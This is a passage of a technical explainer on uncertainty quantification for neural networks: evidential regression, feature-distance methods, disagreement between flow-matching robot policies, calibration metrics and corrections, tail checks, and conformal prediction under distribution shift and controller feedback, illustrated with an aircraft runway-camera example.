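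The problem may not be limited to this loss function. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, showed that the losses proposed for classification networks of this type do not reward a network for representing its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) extends the concern to regression and concludes that no suitable loss seems to exist. Each training picture comes with one true distance, which is enough to score a predicted distribution of distances but apparently not a distribution over such distributions. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, conclude that the resulting estimates of epistemic uncertainty are meaningful only in comparison with each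 other.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Deep Evidential Regression* (2020), one reviewer had raised a similar objection. The reviewer argued that the penalty responds to conflicting evidence, as in a noisy region, rather than to a lack of evidence, and saw no reason why uncertainty should be high far from the training data. Amini and colleagues accepted that they could not guarantee this and relied on their experiments, in which uncertainty rose on unfamiliar inputs. The reviewer raised the score but still called the success "a serendipitous coincidence".

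Later work has repaired parts of the method. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) found that the network stops learning from examples it assigns very high uncertainty, and added a term to the loss to prevent this. For classification, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) give the method a Bayesian interpretation in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*. But they treat the weights as fixed at a single estimate, so the method does not measure uncertainty about the weights, and they accept that the uncertainty it reports does not fall to zero even with unlimited data. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it gives up the original claim that the method measures epistemic uncertainty.

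The critics' case is convincing, so nobody should add an evidential variance to a safety margin in metres. The variance may still be useful for ranking predictions by uncertainty. Meinert and colleagues themselves say that the exact value matters less if high uncertainty only triggers a handover to a person.

### Distance from the training data

The reviewer's second complaint suggests another approach, which is to build in a rise in uncertainty away from the training data. A network's last hidden layer summarises each picture as a list of numbers z, its features. Engineers can record the features of all the training pictures and then measure how far a new picture lies from them. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

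d² = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)

where m is the average of the training features and S is their covariance. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A picture that differs from the average by 1 unit in the first feature has a distance of 1. A picture that differs by 1 unit in the second has a distance of 10, because that feature hardly varied in training.

Measuring an input's distance from the training data takes one run of the network and a little arithmetic. The distance indicates epistemic uncertainty, but in arbitrary units, so engineers still have to work out what a distance of 10 implies in metres. Some versions build the measurement into the network by replacing its last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from its data.

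The method fails if the features discard what is new about an input. A network that has learned to use only the painted line may produce nearly the same features for snow and dry concrete. To avoid this, designers can limit how much each layer shrinks or stretches the differences between inputs. The method also often flags unfamiliar pictures that are harmless. For example, a new hangar beside the runway changes the picture but not the distance from the centreline.

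### Robot policies and disagreement between velocity fields

Current robots often use a single large network, called a policy, to turn camera images and a written instruction into the next movements. Many of these policies use flow matching, which starts from random numbers and changes them in small steps until they form a sequence of actions. At each step, the network outputs a velocity, which gives the direction and speed of the change. Different random starts can lead to different actions.

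The spread of these actions is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty, because a robot can often grasp a bowl equally well from the left or the right. Training five such policies from scratch would also take far too much compute. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by comparing the velocities of two policies, which are made by fine-tuning one pre-trained policy twice on the same data in different random orders.

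The calculation for one observation o (the images, the instruction and the robot's own position) goes as follows.

1. Draw random starting numbers.
2. At the current point x, calculate the velocities v₁ and v₂ that the two policies output.
3. Square the difference between them and multiply it by s/(1 − s), where s is the progress from 0 to 1.
4. Move x one step along the first policy's velocity, and repeat from step 2 until the actions are complete.
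5. Do the same along the second policy's path, then average over steps, paths and random starts.

Because both policies get the same x at every step, two equally good grasps do not count as disagreement if both policies have learned both. The weight s/(1 − s) comes from a theorem that Römer and colleagues prove. For exact velocity fields and the usual straight paths from noise to data, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action distributions is

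KL = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · E‖v₁(x, o) − v₂(x, o)‖² ds

Averaged over pairs, this divergence is approximately an upper bound on the mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. Over the ten steps, the weight rises from 0 to 9, and the last step alone has 47% of the total weight, so disagreement about the nearly finished action affects the result far more than disagreement about noise.

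The score was tested on three policies with between 550 million and 6 billion weights. Across simulated household tasks, higher uncertainty at the start went with lower success. The rank correlation (where 1 would be a perfect match) was between 0.44 and 0.71, 0.05 to 0.17 better than the best earlier method. Measuring only the distance between the finished actions of the two policies did worse, with a correlation of −0.12 for one policy.

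Conformal prediction set the alarm thresholds for failure detection from 10 or 20 successful runs per task, without any examples of failure. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm, was 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. This was 8 percentage points above the best earlier method, which measures how unusual the robot's observations are. On the real robot, balanced accuracy was 73%.

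The gain came from fewer false alarms. The new method raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. If these percentages cover the same runs as the averages, the new method detected about 63% of failures and the earlier one about 70%. A detector that misses more than a third of failures cannot be a robot's only protection. The alarms were also not much earlier. On a score that also rewards early detection, the new method reached 60% and one earlier method reached 58%.

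On the real robot, the two-policy version added 89 milliseconds to each calculation of new actions, which then took 1.53 times as long. Comparing velocities at a single step from a single random start cut the added time to 32 milliseconds but lowered balanced accuracy to 70%. Using four policies raised balanced accuracy to 78% but added 251 milliseconds. The second policy can even be a copy of the first with random noise added to its weights, which gave a balanced accuracy of 68%.

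Römer and colleagues also used the score to decide which tasks a person should demonstrate to the robot. In each round of their fine-tuning method, SAVE, they calculate the uncertainty for a pool of possible starting scenes and average it by task. They then pick a task at random, with higher probability for more uncertain tasks, and request a demonstration from its most uncertain scene. Always choosing the most uncertain scene in the whole pool could waste demonstrations on a few unusual scenes. During fine-tuning, they mix the new demonstrations with older data so that the policy doesn't lose skills it already had.

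The three real tasks were placing a bowl on a plate, stacking a bowl on three others, and putting a Lego brick into a drawer and closing it. After fine-tuning on 150 demonstrations for each method, average success was 47% with SAVE and 39% with the best alternative way of choosing demonstrations. Both figures include partial credit. The weakest alternative reached 22%. In simulation, SAVE's lead over the best alternative was smaller, at 1.9 to 5.1 points.

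Both policies start from the same pre-trained policy and learn from the same data, so they will tend to share mistakes. Ensembles usually have this weakness, but it is probably stronger here. Another limit, which Römer and colleagues mention, is that some scenes look simple but are physically difficult.

Other recent work tries to do without the second policy. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) uses the curvature of the path from noise to action, which is nearly straight when the next action is clear. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) measures how strongly neighbouring paths converge, with stronger convergence indicating lower uncertainty. Both methods use only a single policy's velocity field. They take little compute, but a policy that has confidently learned the wrong action could also produce straight, converging paths.

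### The methods compared

The amount of computation a method needs at run time often determines which one to use. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) note in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* that the components of a digital twin share limited computing power. The programs on an aircraft's computer do too. If the camera network is small, an ensemble of networks with learned variances is a sensible first choice because it estimates both kinds of uncertainty in metres. If the network is very large, there may only be enough computing power for a method that runs it once. None of the methods can detect an error that is present in all the training labels.

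| Method | Kind captured | Extra training | Extra work at run time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | Aleatoric | Almost none | Almost none | Treats systematic error as noise |
| Quantile regression | Aleatoric | One output per quantile | Almost none | Needs much data for extreme quantiles |
| Variational inference | Epistemic | About twice the parameters | Many runs | Spread often too narrow |
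| Monte Carlo dropout | Epistemic | None if dropout is already in use | Many runs | Spread depends on the dropout rate |
| Laplace approximation | Epistemic | None, but needs the curvature | Small for the last layer | Covers one solution only |
| Deep ensemble | Both, with learned variances | About five times | About five times | Misses shared errors |
| Evidential regression | Claims both | A different loss | Almost none | Data do not determine the split |
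| Feature distance | Epistemic, in arbitrary units | Little or none | Small | Confuses unfamiliar with unsafe |
| Velocity-field disagreement | Epistemic | A second fine-tuning | 1.2 to 1.5 times with two policies | Both policies share a pre-trained base |

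## Calibration, or whether stated confidence matches observed errors

A network is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events it gives a probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time. A poorly calibrated network may output a standard deviation of 0.4 metres and still be wrong by a metre most of the time. Engineers can check calibration by comparing the network's stated probabilities with what happened on pictures for which they know the true distance. A rule such as "slow down if the chance of leaving the limit exceeds 1%" depends on calibration, however carefully engineers weighed the consequences when choosing the 1%.

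When a network sorts pictures into categories, its confidence is the probability it gives to the category it chooses. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(chosen category is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

For a quantity such as distance, Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, apply the same idea to quantiles:

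P(true value ≤ stated quantile at level p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

The true distance should therefore be at or below the stated 95% quantile in 95% of pictures.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a network estimates the probability that the aircraft is more than 3 metres off the centreline, and engineers check its estimates on 100 pictures.

| Stated probability | Pictures | More than 3 m off | Observed frequency | Gap |
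|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 9 | 15% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.20 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the stated probability, so calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. This network's forecasts are too extreme at both ends. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of pictures:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.07

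A forecaster who ignores the pictures and always states the base rate of 33% would have an ECE of zero, because the aircraft was more than 3 metres off in 33 of the 100 pictures. But these forecasts would give the steering software no information specific to any picture.

A forecast is sharp when its probabilities are close to 0 or 1, or, for a distance, when its distribution is narrow. The base-rate forecaster is not sharp, and it cannot rank pictures by risk. A network can rank well and still be badly calibrated. Dividing all of this network's probabilities by ten, for example, would preserve its ranking but make it badly calibrated. Calibration also differs from accuracy. A classifier that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is calibrated, but one that is right 95% of the time and always states 99.9% is overconfident.

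Real forecasts take many values, so engineers have to group them into bins, and the ECE depends on the bins they choose. With a single bin for all 100 pictures, the average forecast is 34%, the observed frequency is 33%, and the ECE drops from 0.07 to 0.01 because the errors at the two ends cancel. Narrow bins can make the ECE too high because each one holds few pictures. In a bin of 20 pictures with a true probability of 50%, even a perfect forecaster will show an average gap of about 0.09 by chance. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, count this sensitivity to binning and to small test sets as a major limitation of the ECE.

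A network can also meet the definition for distances while its stated uncertainty is badly wrong for some pictures. Suppose half the pictures have a grey sky and errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and half have a low sun and errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. If the network always gives an interval of ±1.92 metres, the interval will contain the true distance 90% of the time overall, but nearly 100% of the time with a grey sky and only 80% with a low sun. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) shows that even random uncertainties, unrelated to the real errors, can be almost perfectly calibrated by this definition. A better check is to group the pictures by stated standard deviation and compare that figure with the typical error in each group.

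### Scores that reward honesty

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. In the table, the 60 forecasts of 10% contribute 9 × 0.81 + 51 × 0.01 = 7.8, and the other two rows contribute 5.0 each, so the network's score is 17.8 / 100 = 0.178. Lower is better, and the base-rate forecaster gets 0.221, so the network is better by Brier score but not by ECE.

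Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, explain the difference by splitting the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and is 0.221 here. Resolution, 0.053, measures how much the observed frequencies in the rows differ from the base rate. Reliability, 0.010, is the average squared calibration gap. The base-rate forecaster has perfect reliability but no resolution.

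The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and states p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p, and the squared term is smallest when p = q. If the penalty used the absolute difference instead of the squared one, its expected value would be q + p(1 − 2q), so someone who believed the chance was 30% would do best to state 0%.

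The log score, also proper, is minus the logarithm of the probability (or probability density) that the forecast gave to what happened. Up to a constant, it is the loss that trains a network to output a mean and a variance. For distances, engineers also use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) gives as

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the true distance, and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The CRPS is in metres and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

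If the true distance is 2 metres from the mean of a normal forecast, a standard deviation of 0.3 metres gives a CRPS of 1.83 and a log score of 21.9, while a standard deviation of 1.5 metres gives 1.28 and 2.2. Both scores penalise the over-confident forecast more, but the log score does so far more severely, so a few such misses can dominate its average.

### Correcting a network after training

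Guo and colleagues found that the large image classifiers of 2017 were much more overconfident than older, smaller ones. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. They proposed temperature scaling as a remedy.

1. Fix the weights and set aside labelled pictures that the network did not train on.
2. For each picture, take the logits, the raw scores z that the network converts into probabilities.
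3. Divide all the logits by one number T, the temperature, before the conversion, so that the probability of category k is exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T).
4. Choose the T that gives the best average log score on these pictures, and use it for every new picture.

With logits of 4 for "centreline" and 0 for "other marking", the network's confidence in "centreline" is 98%. A temperature of 2 reduces this to 88%. The order of the categories does not change, so accuracy stays the same. For a 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 categories, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction with thousands of parameters raised the ECE to 25.5%, because it overfitted the small set of held-out photographs.

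Kuleshov and colleagues correct forecasts of quantities in a similar way.

1. For each held-out picture, calculate the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the true distance.
2. For each level p, count the share of pictures for which this probability was at most p.
3. Fit a rising curve R through these shares.
4. In each new forecast, replace every cumulative probability F(y) with R(F(y)).

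If only 80 of 100 true distances were below the stated 95% quantile, the procedure relabels it as the 80% quantile. In tests on eight small datasets, it reduced the calibration error of a Bayesian neural network on every one, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. With enough independent data from the same source, it guarantees calibration on average. But it applies the same correction curve R to every picture, so it cannot correct a network that is too cautious under a grey sky and over-confident in glare.

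### Calibration when conditions change

Both corrections assume that new pictures resemble the held-out ones. Ovadia and colleagues tested this in 2019 by distorting photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. The table gives the ECE across these distortions for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

| Method | Median ECE | Upper-quartile ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 |
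| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling still helped, but less as the distortion grew. On a dataset of ad clicks, it gave a worse Brier score than no correction. Ensembles performed best in most of the tests, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

Artificial distortions may not represent real changes, so Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as new hospital scanners and new locations. Ensembles of three again improved calibration under shift, and so did starting from a large pre-trained model. For single networks, the most effective correction was to add unrelated photographs of textures to the images used to fit the temperature, and about one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well. The textures probably help by making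 the network less confident in general, which would explain why calibration on familiar images often got worse. In ensembles, the textures often did harm, and calibrating each member in the ordinary way before averaging worked better.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) report more discouraging results in *Beyond Accuracy*. They tested 16 fixed image encoders (networks that turn pictures into features), most pre-trained, on satellite images with simulated cloud, sensor noise and blur. At the middle of five cloud levels, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. For the encoders pre-trained on satellite or aerial images, the ECE was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Rejecting the least confident 10% of images helped less as the corruption grew, because many errors were made with high confidence. Calibration on clean images did not predict which encoder would be best calibrated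 under cloud (rank correlation 0.07).

Ensembles helped only partly in these tests. Their five members differed only in the final layer and used the same fixed encoder, so they also shared its mistakes. This probably explains much of why the results differ from those of the other two studies, which combined whole networks. However, *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports that on corrupted street scenes, ensembles labelled the images better but did not reliably correct calibration.

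The ECE can also stay low while performance falls dangerously. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. For the detector YOLO11m, a standard accuracy score fell from 0.68 on clear days to 0.32 at night, yet the ECE improved from 0.021 to 0.014. The ECE covers only the objects a detector reports, so missed pedestrians don't affect it. The share of people YOLO11m found fell from 55% to 36%. Mahin and colleagues trained each detector only once, and the night scenes came from a different dataset, so darkness may not account for the whole drop.

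### Checking a probability of 1 in 1,000

Measures averaged over all predictions change little when the stated probabilities of rare events are wrong. Suppose a network always gives a 0.1% chance that the aircraft is outside its 5-metre limit, and the true frequency is 1%. The network understates the risk by a factor of ten, but its ECE is only 0.009, lower than any that Mahin and colleagues measured. Its Brier score is less than 1% worse than if it had stated the true 1%, and its log score is about 25% worse.

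The log score is more sensitive but does not solve the problem. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, cite a proof that no proper score can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. The error may lie so far out in the tail that the two distributions' average scores are practically equal. They also prove that a forecast can be calibrated in the ordinary sense but not in the tail.

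One proposal is to check the tail directly, in two parts. To check how often extreme events occur, engineers divide the number of times the true value exceeded a high threshold by the sum of the stated probabilities that it would. If the probabilities for 10,000 runs add up to 10 but the value exceeds the threshold in 30 runs, the ratio is 3, and the network understates the risk. To check severity, they take only the cases above the threshold and test whether the forecasts were right about how far above it the values would be. A higher threshold isolates the tail better but leaves fewer cases to check.

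Checking even a single stated probability of 1 in 1,000 takes many cases. If the cases are independent, engineers need 2,995 without a violation to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. Even a system with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would fail this test about a quarter of the time. Checking that the stated figure is accurate, and not just an upper limit, takes more data. In 10,000 cases the expected number of violations is 10, but chance could easily produce anywhere from 4 to 17. Estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 96,000 cases.

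A camera that takes ten pictures a second would record that many in under three hours. But conditions change slowly, so three hours of taxiing may contain only a few dozen independent cases. The engineers would have to count separate runs in varied conditions, and start again if they retrained the network.

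## Coverage guarantees from conformal prediction, and when they lapse

Conformal prediction uses a network's past errors to build intervals with guaranteed coverage, which is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the interval. The guarantee needs no assumptions about the network or the shape of its error distribution, and it holds even with few past errors. It does require past and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Using the intervals in a control loop can break this condition. For example, an aircraft moves differently once its steering software starts to use them, so new cases may no longer resemble the past ones.

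### The 90th smallest of 99 errors

The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows.

1. Train the network on one part of the labelled pictures, then fix its weights.
2. Run it on n other pictures with known distances and record the absolute error for each.
3. Choose α, the share of misses to allow, and calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Sort the errors and take the kth smallest as the half-width q.
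5. For each new picture, state an interval from q below the network's output to q above it.

With 99 past errors and a 90% target, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 metres, an output of 3.0 metres becomes an interval from 2.2 to 3.8 metres.

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration cases and the new case could be reordered without changing their joint probability. Independent cases from the same source meet this condition. If the 99 past errors and the new one are ranked from smallest to largest without ties, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the true distance when the new error is no larger than q, the 90th smallest past error, which means that its rank is 90 or lower. The probability of this is exactly 90%, and ties can only raise it. A poor network gets the same coverage as a good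 one, but with wider intervals.

Ranks also explain why high coverage takes many cases. The new error is the largest of all with probability 1/(n + 1), and no finite half-width from this method exceeds the largest past error. A 99.9% target allows one miss in 1,000, so engineers need at least 999 calibration cases. With exactly 999, the half-width is the largest error among them. With fewer, it is infinite under the rule that Binny and Dixit (2025) give in *Who Moved My Distribution?*

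The calibration pictures must not come from the training set, because a network's errors are usually smaller on training pictures than on new ones. Pictures from a single taxi run are also a poor choice, because they are not independent. Engineers can instead reduce each run to one number, such as its largest error, and treat each run as one calibration case. The interval then covers a whole run, much like the intervals over a forecast horizon in the next section.

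### Averages over situations and calibration sets

The 90% is marginal coverage, an average over all the situations the aircraft meets. Conditional coverage, the coverage in one particular situation, can be lower, as in the earlier example of the grey sky and the low sun. The shortfall can be much larger if the difficult condition is rare. In the following invented example, 90% of pictures show a clear runway and 10% show snow, and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero.

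| | Clear runway | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the error | 0.3 m | 1.5 m |
| Coverage with one half-width of 0.63 m | 96% | 33% |
| Half-width needed for 90% coverage | 0.49 m | 2.47 m |

Using the same half-width of 0.63 metres for every interval gives 90% coverage overall, so the guarantee holds. But on snow, where a correct interval matters most, two out of three intervals do not contain the true distance.

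Group-wise calibration repairs this by repeating the procedure separately for each condition. It assumes that the software can identify each picture's group in operation, and that cases within each group are exchangeable. It also needs enough cases in every group. If only 10 of the 99 calibration pictures show snow, the 90% half-width for snow is the largest of those 10 errors, and a 95% half-width would be infinite. Coverage can still vary within a group, for example between light and heavy snow. Making the groups smaller does not solve the problem, because statisticians have proved that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual picture with intervals of useful width without further assumptions.

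Another option is to divide each error by the network's predicted standard deviation before ranking, then multiply the resulting threshold by the predicted standard deviation for a new image to set its interval. Intervals are then wider on images where the network predicts more uncertainty. The overall guarantee holds however inaccurate the predicted standard deviations are, but coverage on snowy images improves only if they are roughly right for those images.

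The 90% is also an average over calibration sets. An engineer normally has one set and uses it for every later picture, and if its errors are unusually small, coverage will be below 90%. With 99 errors per set, coverage has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across sets, and about 6% of sets give coverage below 85%. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) likewise warns that a user who asks for 90% may get closer to 85%. With 999 errors, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

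Engineers who want confidence in their one calibration set can choose a higher rank. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, take the smallest k that satisfies

P(B ≤ k − 1) ≥ 1 − δ

where B is the number of successes in n independent trials with success probability 1 − α, and δ is the accepted chance of an unlucky calibration set. With 99 errors, a 90% target and δ = 5%, this gives the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th. For a 99.9% target with the same δ, the minimum number of cases rises from 999 to 2,995, the same number as in the earlier test of a 1-in-1,000 violation rate.

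### Known and bounded shifts

These guarantees fail under distribution shift. If the aircraft in the example moves to an airfield where half the pictures show snow, the coverage of the ±0.63-metre interval falls from 90% to 64%.

If engineers know how the mixture of pictures has changed, they can weight the calibration cases, a method that Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues proposed in 2019. The weight w(x) is how common pictures like x are now, divided by how common they were in calibration. Here it is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for snow and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for a clear runway. The half-width is the smallest q for which the cases with errors up to q satisfy

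Σ w(xᵢ) ≥ (1 − α) × (total weight of all calibration cases + w(x) of the new picture)

With equal weights, this is the original rule. With many calibration cases, the half-width in the example rises to 1.92 metres, which restores 90% coverage overall but not on snowy pictures. With only 89 clear and 10 snowy calibration pictures, the half-width depends almost entirely on the 10 snowy ones, and the 99 weighted cases are equivalent to only about 36 equally weighted ones.

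Weighting assumes that only the mix of images has changed and that the errors on any given kind of image are distributed as before, so it would not help after a maintenance crew had moved the centreline. It also requires correct weights, which engineers usually have to estimate, and it cannot correct for conditions absent from the calibration data.

Engineers who know only a limit on the shift can widen the interval to maintain coverage. Suppose the errors in up to 5% of cases could become arbitrarily large, and the rest could grow by at most 0.2 metres. With 99 past errors and a 90% target, the engineers take the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th and add 0.2 metres. If 10% or more of cases could change arbitrarily, no finite half-width would guarantee 90% coverage. The method assumes that the limit is correct, which engineers cannot confirm from the calibration data.

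A generous limit makes the intervals very wide. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) reduces this widening for a robot that moves among other agents. Its method trains a generative model to produce synthetic trajectories for an observable condition, such as the current traffic density. It then calibrates on the synthetic data and enlarges the intervals only to cover the remaining difference between synthetic and real trajectories. In simulations, this led to fewer safety violations than calibrating once on the original data. The enlargement was still necessary, so the method still requires a limit on the generative model's error.

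### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès proposed a method in 2021 that makes no assumption about how the data change. It adjusts the allowed miss rate after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target long-run miss rate, αₜ is the miss rate used to calculate the interval at step t, errₜ is 1 if that interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises αₜ by 0.005, so nine hits cancel out one miss.

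The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. If αₜ falls below 0, the interval becomes infinite and cannot miss, so the next update raises αₜ. If αₜ exceeds 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so the next update lowers αₜ. Since αₜ can therefore leave the range from 0 to 1 by at most one step, the observed miss rate must approach the target over time. After T steps from a start at α₁ = 0.1, the two rates differ by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γT), which is 1.9 percentage points for γ = 0.05 and T = 1,000.

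Adaptive methods limit the average miss rate over time, but not the miss rate at any particular moment. Misses can cluster on the one snowy stretch of runway, while easy stretches bring average coverage back to 90%. With γ = 0.005, the intervals can miss about 20 times in a row before they become infinite, or for about two seconds at ten pictures a second. A larger γ shortens such a streak to three misses, but the interval width then swings sharply even in steady conditions. Rahaman and colleagues reject adaptive methods because an average over time does not ensure safety at each point.

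The method also needs the true value soon after it produces each prediction interval. It can therefore be used to forecast a pedestrian's position one second ahead, because the actual position can be observed a second later. It can be used with the runway camera only if another instrument measures the position. Some safety filters nevertheless use adaptive intervals, with additional safeguards described in a later section.

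### When the intervals change the controller

Suppose engineers calibrate the camera network on runs in which the aircraft stays close to the centreline. They then program the aircraft to turn back more sharply whenever the interval extends beyond the 5-metre limit. Sharper turns give the camera more oblique views, on which the network's errors may be larger, but the intervals still come from runs under the old controller. Recalibrating on new runs changes the intervals, which changes the controller again.

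The same circular dependence arises when people react to the machine. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car and a pedestrian. The car plans around an interval for the pedestrian's path, but whether and how the pedestrian crosses depends on what the car does, so data about pedestrians in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with data about those in front of an accelerating one.

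*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same group, gives an extreme example. A machine starts at a position between 0 and 1 and must not go below 0. A positive command decreases the position, but the engineers' model assumes that it increases it. During calibration, the command is always −0.3, so the position rises and every run is safe. The model predicts movement in the wrong direction, and the 90% quantile of its largest error per run is 1.34.

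The engineers then add a control barrier function, a safety rule that corrects any command that could take the machine out of its safe region. They set its margin for model error to 1.34. According to the model, a command of −0.3 would lower the position, so the rule replaces it with a command of at least 0.84. In reality, this drives the machine below 0 within the first third of every run. The model error now exceeds 1.34 every time, so coverage has dropped from 90% to zero. Few engineers would overlook a reversed control, but the example shows that a correctly calibrated interval can make a safe system unsafe.

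### Recalibrating until the intervals settle

Binny and Dixit solve this by repeating the calibration until the intervals stop changing. In each round, they simulate 250 runs with the current margins, calculate new half-widths from the prediction errors, and move the margins 80% or 90% of the way towards them.

Whether this settles depends on how much the half-width changes when the distribution of trajectories changes, and how much the trajectories change when the half-width does. If the product of these two sensitivities is below 1, the process converges to a fixed point, where runs under the final controller produce the same half-width that the controller already uses. With a product of 0.5 and no smoothing, for example, four rounds would reduce a gap of 1 metre from the fixed point to about 6 centimetres. The coverage guarantee applies only at the fixed point, not during the earlier rounds.

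Binny and Dixit tested the method on simulated vehicles whose paths cross. With two vehicles, only one used intervals, and up to 15% of predictions were allowed to miss. With three, all of them used intervals, and the limit was 10%. A run counted as a success if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and there were no collisions.

| | Two vehicles: collisions | Misses | Success | Three vehicles: collisions | Misses | Success |
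|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervals | 43.0% | – | 57.0% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Calibrated repeatedly | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Same, with predictor retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

Calibrating once was too cautious with two vehicles, sometimes causing deadlock, and far too optimistic with three. An engineer could not have predicted the direction of the error. Repeated calibration brought the miss rate much closer to the limit in both cases, but the results still fell short of the theoretical guarantee. With three vehicles and no retraining, 11.0% of predictions missed, exceeding the limit. The guarantee is also stricter than this percentage, since it counts a whole run as a miss if any prediction at a given number of steps ahead fails. In the same three-vehicle experiment,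 the margins began to change again with further iterations, so the fixed point was unstable and the condition for convergence probably did not hold.

### Allowing for the next change of controller

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* aims for safety in every round. Its method, adversarially robust conformal prediction, enlarges the interval by the most that the coming change of controller could add to any error. Let r be the current radius around the pedestrian's predicted path, and q the radius that calibration under the current controller gives. The new radius has to satisfy

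r_new ≥ q + κ|r_new − r|

where κ is the most that an error can grow per metre of change in the radius. It combines how strongly the car's commands respond to the radius with how strongly the pedestrian responds to the commands. For κ below 1, the smallest solution is

- (q + κr) / (1 + κ) if q is at or below r
- (q − κr) / (1 − κ) if q is above r

In a quadcopter simulation, the radius r started at 8 metres, the first calibration gave q = 1.31 metres, and κ was 0.6. The new radius was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 metres. Jumping to 1.31 metres would have changed the controller so much that the calibration might no longer have applied.

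With confidence 1 − δ over the calibration data, the next controller's runs are guaranteed to stay within the new radius with probability at least 1 − α. This assumes that the starting radius is safe, κ is a true upper limit, and the planner can find a path that respects the radius. The convergence proof also requires κ to be below 1/3, because the distance from the fixed point is multiplied by up to 2κ/(1 − κ) in each round, and this factor must be below 1.

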